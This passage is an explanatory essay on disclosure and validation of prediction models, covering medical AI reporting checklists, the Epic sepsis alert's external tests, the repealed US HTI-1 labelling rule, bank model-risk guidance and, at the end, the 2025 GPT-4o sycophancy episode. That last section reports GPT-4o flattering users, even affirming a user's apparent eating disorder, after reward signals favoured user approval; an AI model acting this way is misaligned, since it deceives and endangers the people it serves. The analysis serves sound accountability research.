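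Reviewers don't always agree about what counts as specifying a model. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 cancer studies, reports average adherence to TRIPOD+AI of 60%, with a perfect score for model specification. The reviewers probably gave credit for naming the type of model, since it is unlikely that all 28 teams published usable models when only one of the 22 covid-19 teams did.

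*Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote three reports on clinical models, using a 28-item checklist based on TRIPOD+AI. A language model judged that the reports met 96% of the checklist, while human markers gave them 82%. One reason for the difference was that the language model accepted a statement that code was "available upon request", while the humans wanted a public repository. If journals leave this checking to software, the items on access may be the first that papers can satisfy without making anything public.

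There is less evidence on TRIPOD-LLM itself. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, checked 246 radiology papers published up to the end of 2024 against selected elements of TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM, a shorter checklist for the same kind of study. Every paper named its model, but only 28% gave the exact version, 36% the date of access and 41% the full prompts. 23% reported how many times the researchers asked the model the same question, which readers need to know because a language model can answer differently each time.

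Suh and colleagues also compared papers from before and after 25 July 2024, when the TRIPOD-LLM preprint appeared. Reporting of version and date barely changed, and the share of papers that gave full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. This comparison doesn't really test the checklist, because the later papers came out within about five months of the preprint, and many of the researchers had probably finished their experiments before they could have read it.

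The review *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney disease. Most described their background and aims adequately, but many omitted details of the data and prompts, and few shared code.

### Dates and settings outside medicine

The same gaps exist in other fields. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched a general index of academic work for papers published between 2022 and early 2026 and found 18,574 that test a named language model on an applied task. They used a language model to extract the details from the abstracts, and from the full text where it was available (about a quarter of the papers).

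The evaluation date appeared in 18.4% of full texts, with shares of 28% in medicine and 5% in coding. Some models have a reasoning mode, a setting in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. For these models, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether the mode was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model, although the share had reached 3% by 2026.

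These omissions make it hard to tell which models the researchers tested. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, 810 papers from 2025 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 174 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others wrote only "ChatGPT", a name OpenAI has used for several models. The auditors treated the name alone as meaning a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023, so some of those papers may well have tested something better. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

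The exact percentages may not hold for other papers, because those with a freely available full text are not a random sample and standards differ between journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 51% gave the date of the queries, 49% the exact prompt and 97% the model version. In the radiology review, 28% gave the model version, probably because its reviewers wanted the precise release, while Ko and colleagues accepted "GPT-4".

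Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for studies that test an existing model. Its 13 items start with the provider's exact identifier for the model, how it was accessed and when it was tested. Later items cover the reasoning mode and how much reasoning the model was allowed, any tools or web search, the software built around the model, the prompts, and the number of runs per question. The last item requires conclusions that match the evidence. They suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it lacks the version, the reasoning mode or a clear statement of whether its claims concern the best available models or a cheaper tier. They estimate that two sentences could supply all of this. The rejection criteria are still unsettled, since a companion document lists a missing version or date as the grounds instead.

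Gringras and Salahshoor justify their new checklist partly by saying that TRIPOD-LLM does not cover the conditions under which researchers test a model. This is an exaggeration, because TRIPOD-LLM already requires the version, the prompts, the sampling settings and, for closed models, the date. But it does not mention reasoning modes, tools or surrounding software, and those omissions are serious. A model with web search and a long time to reason may give quite different answers from the same model without them, and researchers can satisfy TRIPOD-LLM without saying which one they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor would be happy for existing checklists to absorb their items, and TRIPOD-LLM's panel could add them at one of its meetings.

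Even a perfect VERSIO-AI report would only identify the version that the researchers queried. People outside the company that owns it can repeat the test only while the company still offers that version.

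## A hospital sepsis alert and the US labelling rule repealed in 2026

A company can keep a simple model as secret as a complicated one. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software for hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. The model calculates a score from the patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

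Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression. The penalty keeps coefficients small during fitting unless the data strongly support larger ones, but the result is still an equation like EuroSCORE II's. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built and tested the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Epic could have published the equation but chose not to. It did not have to follow TRIPOD, because journals apply the checklist to papers, and a company can sell a model without submitting a paper.

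### The test at Michigan Medicine

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the alert on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The study counted a score of 6 or more, the hospital's own threshold, as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
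| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because doctors had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients. The hospital therefore had about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

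In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. It said that the threshold was relatively low and would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would do better with a higher one. A higher threshold would cut the false alarms, but the model would miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. Changing the threshold would not change the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 1 as having "static coefficients", so tuning is very unlikely to have meant re-estimating the equation.

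Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, offers a better defence of Epic in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account from the university's health policy institute. He accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and says the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

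Later work made the timing problem look worse. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in which the model looked accurate largely because it could use data that staff recorded once they suspected sepsis. HealthITAnalytics reports that its accuracy was about 53%, close to guessing, when it used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from outside tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

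### What secrecy prevented

Epic denied that the model was secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that administrators at customer hospitals could see "the full mathematical formula and model inputs" on their own systems, and that customers could find accuracy figures on a website. Researchers elsewhere and patients still could not see the formula. Following TRIPOD's full-model item would have made it public, and the model was not too complex to publish.

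Publishing version 1's equation would probably have exposed one weakness sooner. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the possible reasons for that version's poor results. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so anyone who saw that term in the equation could have guessed that some alerts would come too late to be useful.

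However, the Michigan researchers did not need the coefficients to discover that the alert worked badly. They needed the scores and their times, and records of which patients developed sepsis and when doctors treated them. A hospital that uses the model already has this data.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it to predict sepsis under a standard clinical definition, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Each retrained copy has its own parameters, so Epic could no longer publish a single set.

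Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits between August 2023 and March 2025 at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the health systems, they set the threshold in each one at the score where the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
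| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged visits that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, whose AUC in the same systems was between 0.65 and 0.84. Most alerts were still false, which a hospital that saw only the AUC might not expect. This was true even at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which had the highest AUC, 0.92. Out of 10,000 visits there, about 180 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 108 of them. It also flagged about 4% of the other 9,820, which is 393 false alarms.

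Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time (last row of the table). These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model gave no usable warning for them.

In an editorial on the 2021 study, doctors from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente worried that hospitals might be unable to validate more complex models locally. The test of version 2 suggests that this was too pessimistic. Although the model is much harder to interpret than its predecessor, the researchers tested it in much the same way, by comparing scores with outcomes.

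### The 31 source attributes

Many hospitals install sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, as Wong and colleagues point out, so they depend on what the vendor tells them. In January 2024 the US health department's technology office, ONC, finalised a rule called HTI-1 that made vendors tell them more. ONC certifies health record software, and although certification is voluntary, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software, according to the National Law Review. A condition of certification can therefore apply to companies that never submit a paper to a journal.

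From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to show its users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main subjects these attributes covered. The table below sorts those subjects by whether a truthful answer rules anything out.

| Subject | Verdict | For the sepsis model | For a language model |
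|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and funding | Empty | The same for both versions | Easy to answer, but uninformative about behaviour |
| Intended use and patients | Mostly empty | Both versions warn of sepsis in adults | May cover almost any task |
| Known risks and limits | Constraining if specific | Would reveal the first-hour gap in version 2 | Useful if the developer names particular failures |
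| Training data and inputs | Partly constraining | Could reveal that antibiotics were an input | Any text can be an input |
| Validation and performance | Constraining if the method is clear | Depends on how the developer defined and timed sepsis | Useful for one defined task at a time |
| Monitoring and maintenance | A plan is empty, local results are constraining | Local results would have exposed version 1 | Useful if repeated after each update |

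Performance figures on the label might have reassured hospitals about a bad model. Epic could truthfully have listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1. Its own figures for version 2 were 0.83 to 0.86. A hospital that saw only these two ranges could not have known that only version 2's would prove about right in Michigan. It also needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis and whether scores from after the start of treatment counted. HTI-1 required a description of any external validation, but a short description could leave out both points.

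Developers could also mark external validation as "not available". TRIPOD-LLM gives researchers who study a closed model the same option, but the answer is more informative here because it comes from the developer. A hospital that reads it on a sepsis alert learns that the vendor has no external validation to show.

Local results would have been the most useful attribute for version 1, because the Michigan figure of 0.63 was a local result. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), software also had to let certain users write and revise the attributes. A hospital could therefore add its own findings to the label, but someone there still had to produce them.

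The labels were only for users of the software. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic as the source for Epic's version 2 accuracy figures. The meeting took place in February 2025, a month after the labels became compulsory. They may well have seen the label too, but readers of their paper can't look it up.

A single validation covers little of what a language model does. A sepsis model, by contrast, has only one kind of output, so a good test of its scores covers nearly everything it does. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. The vendor could take 200 records that mention a penicillin allergy and report how many summaries leave it out. That figure would measure only one behaviour, and a single space for "performance" on the label lets the vendor choose which behaviour to report.

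### The repeal

In December 2025 the technology office, then known as ASTP/ONC, proposed a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to its fact sheet, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule of 26 October 2026 removes 14 and revises seven. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the office had scaled the plan back considerably. Pennic (2026) notes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule keeps the basic privacy and security criteria.

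The source-attribute requirement ends on 28 December 2026, as does developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The office expects the whole rule, not just the change to the labels, to save $1.55 billion.

The office set out its case for repeal in the proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). One reason was that President Trump had revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI and told agencies to review what they had done under it. ASTP/ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the labels more than six months before that order was issued, but said that they shared many of its aims.

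The office also argued that the labels were not producing the expected benefits. In HTI-1, it had estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone, by leading hospitals to choose more sensitive models. But software developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the labels. After nearly a year, the office had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or edited an attribute, or that any hospital had dropped a bad algorithm because of one.

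Developers also objected that the rule applied to companies selling certified record software but not to others selling similar AI. ASTP/ONC accepted that it lacked the power to treat them all alike. The objection is a fair complaint about competition, but it is irrelevant to whether the labels were informative.

The final rule gives similar reasons, according to Nonalgorithmic: clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the labels were for the people who choose, buy and oversee a hospital's software, not for clinicians on a ward. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for record-software companies, said it was pleased that the office had adopted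 a number of its recommendations. Several of the complaints in the proposal came from the association's earlier letter to the office.

Relying on other regulators for safety leaves a gap because many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, as Nonalgorithmic points out. Only the nondiscrimination rule applies to those tools. A sepsis alert that missed two thirds of cases in every group of patients would work badly, but it wouldn't obviously be discriminatory.

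### Unused labels and empty labels

The evidence that nobody used the labels is thin. ASTP/ONC relied on what developers had told it and on the lack of published evidence to the contrary. In the same proposal, it had much better data to show that clinicians use a function for merging medical records. It cited vendors' own reports, including one that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications. It gave no such count for the labels, so readers can't tell from the proposal how often hospitals opened them.

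Some evidence points the other way, though it is no stronger. *ONC HTI-1*, a chapter of a self-published guide to governing hospital AI, says that the rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt the model card as a standard format. The chapter also includes the attributes in its own checklist for hospitals considering a new tool. The commenters described this kind of use, which a count of what doctors click on during a shift would miss.

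Even if very few people used the labels, they could still have been informative, because a truthful answer rules out the same possibilities however many people read it. HTI-1 required developers to supply the attributes, but it didn't require hospitals to read them, compare two products or switch off a tool with poor results.

Hospitals may do little even with very informative results, as the history of version 1 shows. The 2021 figures were precise and published in a leading medical journal, and Epic had offered a better model since 2022. Yet in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, by Epic's own count, while 95 had moved to version 2. Some of those still using version 1 may have been about to switch, or may have found that it worked well enough on their patients. But if they didn't switch within four years of a published failure, the lack of visible effects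 from a label in its first year is very weak evidence about the label's content.

ONC was right about part of the list. A nurse responding to an alert has no use for the name of the tool's funder, and a hospital's buying committee has little. It could have dropped attributes like that and kept the known limits, the validation results with their definitions, and the local results. This would have met only some of the developers' objections, since validation is probably the most expensive part.

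Nonalgorithmic contrasts the repeal with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after review by human clinicians. The programme kept a record of the decisions, so nobody had to interpret a vendor's description to learn these rates. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, later obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit.

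Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so at purchase and at every update. Large hospitals can more easily insist on this than small ones, which are also less likely to have staff who could test a model. For a sepsis alert, the most valuable clause might be the right to keep every score with its time and to publish what the hospital finds, although the federal list doesn't include this right.

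## US bank guidance on model risk, which excludes generative AI

Nobody was assigned to read the hospital labels, which made it easier for the health department to argue that nobody used them. By contrast, when a large American bank builds a model to predict which borrowers will default, it assigns a second group of employees, the validators, to read the documentation and look for faults. Government examiners can then inspect the work of both groups.

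The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, set out this arrangement in joint guidance in April 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 all three regulators replaced it with guidance that excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that takes actions with some independence).

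### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

SR 11-7 set a demanding standard for documentation. It should be detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions, as quoted in *What is SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management?*, a guide by the software vendor CIMCON. For a regression that predicts defaults, a bank can meet this standard by recording the equation, the loans used to fit it and the kinds of borrower it works badly for. A newcomer could then work out by hand why one applicant scored worse than another, as readers of the EuroSCORE II paper can for patients.

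The guidance did not require banks to publish these documents, which are for validators, managers, auditors and examiners. Rejected borrowers and university researchers therefore can't look up the equation. But because the documents are confidential, a bank doesn't need to hide the code from its own validators to keep it from competitors, so validators can often examine more than readers of a medical paper can.

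The OCC (2011) named three parts of a sound validation. The first is conceptual soundness, meaning that the design, the assumptions and the choice of data make sense. The second is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 5% did, it underestimated the risk, as EuroSCORE II did in Bogotá. The third is ongoing monitoring, which is needed because customers, products and the economy change after the bank starts using the model.

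Regulators also expect validators to provide "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise, independence and standing inside the bank to get a model changed. The medical checklists have no equivalent.

### The 2026 revision

The Federal Reserve issued the replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), as SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

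The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain in scope, so the guidance covers a credit model made of thousands of decision trees but not a chatbot. Without the footnote, the guidance's definition of a model might not have settled whether language models were covered. A language model calculates probabilities, but the bank uses the letter or summary it produces, which is hardly a quantitative estimate.

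The agencies also softened the guidance for the models it still covers. In 2011 the OCC told banks what they "should" do, while the new text mostly describes what "sound practice" involves. Almost the only "should" left is in the footnote on generative AI, which leaves the choice of controls to each bank's risk-management practices. The part on documentation is now two sentences long and doesn't mention readers new to the model. The agencies add that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act if a bank breaks the law or manages model risk so badly that it amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

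Another change makes it easier to validate machine-learning models. The agencies accept that reviewing a model's theory may not be the most practical way to judge its conceptual soundness. Validators may instead use interpretability measures, such as estimates of how much each input affects the output, or benchmark the model against others.

The agencies planned to follow this with a request for information, a formal call for public comment. According to the OCC's bulletin from the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the request would come "in the near future" and cover model risk generally, with particular attention to banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In early December, more than seven months later, there was no sign that the agencies had issued it, so its exact questions are not yet public. They had put broad questions to the public once before, in the CFPB's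 2021 *Request for information and comment on financial institutions' use of artificial intelligence*, which covered how institutions used AI, how they controlled it, what difficulties they had and whether clarifications from the agencies would help.

### Validating a model that drafts replies to complaints

Suppose a bank uses an outside company's language model to draft replies to customer complaints. The model receives the complaint, the customer's account history and the bank's policies, and an employee checks each draft before sending it. The bank sends 50,000 of these replies a year. One customer complains about a $35 overdraft fee. The draft politely explains the fee and says the bank can't refund it, but the bank's policy allows every customer one refund a year.

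A review of conceptual soundness works for the parts the bank built. Validators can read the system prompt and ask whether an instruction to "resolve the complaint quickly" will encourage promises the bank can't keep. They can check that the policy documents are up to date, and ask why the bank chose this model and which complaints it used for testing.

The bank has almost nothing to examine in the model itself. Nobody wrote down a theory of how a complaint leads to a reply, and the bank has neither the weights nor a detailed account of the training data. In SR 26-2, the agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods, but still consider it sound practice to understand a vendor model's design and development data. A bank using a closed language model can hardly do this.

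The old documentation standard would not have helped much here. A newcomer could read a general account of how language models are trained and produce text and learn, in a sense, how the model operates, but not whether the letters contain made-up refunds.

The alternatives to theoretical review are of some use. Interpretability research on a model's internals requires the weights, but without them validators could still delete one line of the account history and see whether the draft changes, which would give them some evidence about that letter. Benchmarking is easier. Validators could give 300 complaints to this model, a second model and experienced staff, and compare the replies. But someone would then have to judge which replies were better, which is already outcomes analysis.

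Outcomes analysis checks a model's output against what later happens. A bank can see whether a borrower defaults, but usually no later event shows whether a letter was right. The bank therefore has to define failure for letters itself, and each of the obvious definitions misses some bad letters.

| What the bank could count | A bad letter that would pass |
|---|---|
| Statements that contradict the account records | One that is accurate but omits the customer's right to a refund |
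| Promises that bank policy doesn't allow | One that wrongly refuses a refund |
| Customers who complain again within 60 days | One so discouraging that the customer gives up |
| Drafts that employees correct | One with a plausible mistake that the employee misses |

Repeat complaints are probably the worst measure, though the most tempting because the bank already has the data. The overdraft letter might score well on it, because a customer who believes there is no refund may not complain again. A bank that chose between models this way could end up with the one that most discouraged customers from pursuing their complaints.

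A better definition would count a draft as a failure if it misstates the customer's account or the bank's policy, or leaves out something the customer is entitled to. With this definition, the usual statistics apply. If the validators check 300 drafts and find six failures, the failure rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 350 to 2,150 bad drafts a year. If the bank also records the model version, the prompt and the definition of a failure, the result is constraining, at least for the validators and examiners who can repeat the test. The validators should also run some complaints several times, since the same complaint can produce different drafts.

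An employee checks each letter before it goes to the customer. If employees catch five of the six failures, one letter in 300 goes out wrong. But employees who see 98 good drafts in every 100 may stop reading closely. The bank could occasionally insert known errors into the drafts and count how many the employees catch.

Ongoing monitoring carries over best. A default model's equation stays the same while the borrowers change, but the vendor of the complaints tool may also change the model, so the bank has to watch both the complaints and the model. To tell which has changed, the bank can run a fixed set of old complaints every month alongside a fresh sample, with the same prompt and policy documents. If failures rise on the fixed set, the model has probably changed, and if they rise only on the fresh sample, the complaints have probably changed.

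Samples of 300 are rather small for this. If the next fresh sample had twelve failures instead of six, the observed rate would double, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. Rare errors are even harder to measure. If none of the 300 drafts falsely tells a customer that a legal deadline has passed, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 500 drafts a year.

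### Restraint or a gap

There is a decent case for leaving such tools out. The 2011 guidance lasted fifteen years, and detailed advice about the language models of April 2026 would have gone out of date much sooner. The Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a post on a compliance blog, argues that requiring model validation for a drafting assistant "produces paperwork, not assurance". The post also points out that other rules still apply. For example, a bank that uses a language model to help reject loan applicants must still give them specific reasons under a federal fair-lending regulation.

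*SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a blog post from FINOS, an open-source group for the finance industry, describes the exclusion as "not a retreat" but an opening for the industry to respond to the request for information. That argument is less persuasive in December than it was in May, because regulators have still not issued the request.

Others see a gap. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that the agencies left bankers to resolve many concerns about AI on their own, especially about agents. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have tools they could use now. Six months before the revision, the CBA (2025), a trade group for consumer banks, wrote that the 2011 guidance was still "an effective foundation" as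 banks took up AI, but wanted the agencies to clarify it.

The complaints example mostly supports critics of the exclusion. It is fair to call a review of conceptual soundness paperwork, but counting wrong letters produces real evidence, and so does repeating the count each month. The agencies had also already accepted benchmarking for models whose theory is hard to review. Including generative AI would have added few formal obligations for banks, since examiners can't criticise them merely for ignoring the guidance. The best argument for the exclusion is that banks may treat guidance as binding even when regulators tell them it isn't, and might then have spent months on a theoretical review of a tool with no underlying theory.

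The OCC has since moved some way towards the critics' position. On 4 November 2026 it gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", its new name for AI, following an executive order. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out (OCC, 2026). According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, certain model-risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems. Banks may need to adapt them for systems whose outputs vary and whose vendors keep updating them. Monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could do serious harm. However, the framework sets no expectations for banks.

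The OCC suggests judging risk by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Morrison Foerster's list of things a bank may document includes the data and systems the AI may access and the actions it could take. Limits on access can prevent some actions even if nobody understands the model. If the complaints tool has no connection to the payment system or the outgoing mail, it can't pay a refund or send a letter by itself. A system prompt instruction not to pay refunds would provide much less assurance.

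State agencies, not the OCC, supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers in September. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that regulators had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June. An examiner could therefore come across the overdraft letter at a bank of almost any size, but might struggle to act on it because the federal agencies have recently raised the threshold for criticising banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked them to reverse this change because of the growing risks from AI.

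## Two updates that changed behaviour: GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

The bank with the complaints tool had to keep checking the tool's drafts because the vendor could change the model at any time. In 2025, two companies changed their chatbots in ways that the public noticed within days. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it began to flatter users. In July, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Both companies later explained what had gone wrong, and we can use their explanations to judge whether outsiders would have learned anything useful from disclosure items on versions, updates, stated goals and pre-specified outcomes.

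### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. GPT-4o's sycophancy went well beyond compliments. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT replied with slogans praising hunger.

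OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, came out on 29 April and says little more than that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, called it "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out three days later and describes the training and testing in some detail.

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how memory was used and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

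To see how this can happen, suppose an honest answer and a flattering one get the following scores, and training favours whichever has the higher total.

| | Main signal | User feedback | Total with 20% weight on feedback | Total with 40% weight on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Flattering answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as user feedback has less than a third of the weight, and above that the flattering one scores higher. A developer on either side of that threshold could truthfully write "we train on user feedback, among other signals". OpenAI published no weights in either account. The weights alone would have been of little use to outsiders, who would also have needed to know how each signal scored millions of answers.

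### What the tests measured

Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions, had experienced staff chat with it, ran safety evaluations, and gave it to a small number of users to compare their reactions with those of other users. The fixed tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff who chatted with it felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

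The release process didn't include a measure of flattery, so none could block the release. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not incorporated that work into the release tests. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

The user trial was a poor substitute. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the same kind of approval, so a good trial result was weak evidence that the training had gone well. This was a little like testing EuroSCORE II on the patients used to fit it. TRIPOD-LLM's item on pre-specified metrics would not have exposed the problem either, because OpenAI could have named these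 metrics in advance and truthfully reported good results on them.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Anyone who tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT that week might have had the old version, the new one, or the new one with a corrected prompt. The date would usually narrow this down, but not on the days when OpenAI was switching users over. The name didn't show which version was in use, since OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness without renaming it.

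OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the trial results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

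### A stated goal that fitted both versions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, already had a rule against flattery. The version in force came out on 11 April, two weeks before the update. A section headed "Don't be sycophantic" says the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and an answer that only praises the poem breaks the rule.

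A developer could therefore have completed item 6b of TRIPOD-LLM, on alignment goals, by copying out this section. The answer would have been a truthful account of the company's goals both on 23 April, when the old version was running, and on 26 April, when the flattering one was. The item therefore cannot be used to tell a flattering model from one that is not, even when both are versions of the same company's model.

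The answer did not necessarily become false when the model started to flatter, because a company can fail to achieve a goal that it really has. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec is "not a claim" that the models already behave this way perfectly. It gives several reasons why they may not: training can lag behind the text, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, it can't cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere. The April update looks like a case of accidentally teaching the wrong thing.

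The same document argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". This is a fair point, because after April OpenAI could hardly have claimed that it wanted ChatGPT to behave like this, and critics could cite the company's own rule against it. Outsiders can also get ideas for tests from the *Model Spec*, such as the bad haiku, but they can't learn from it how often a particular version of the model breaks the rule.

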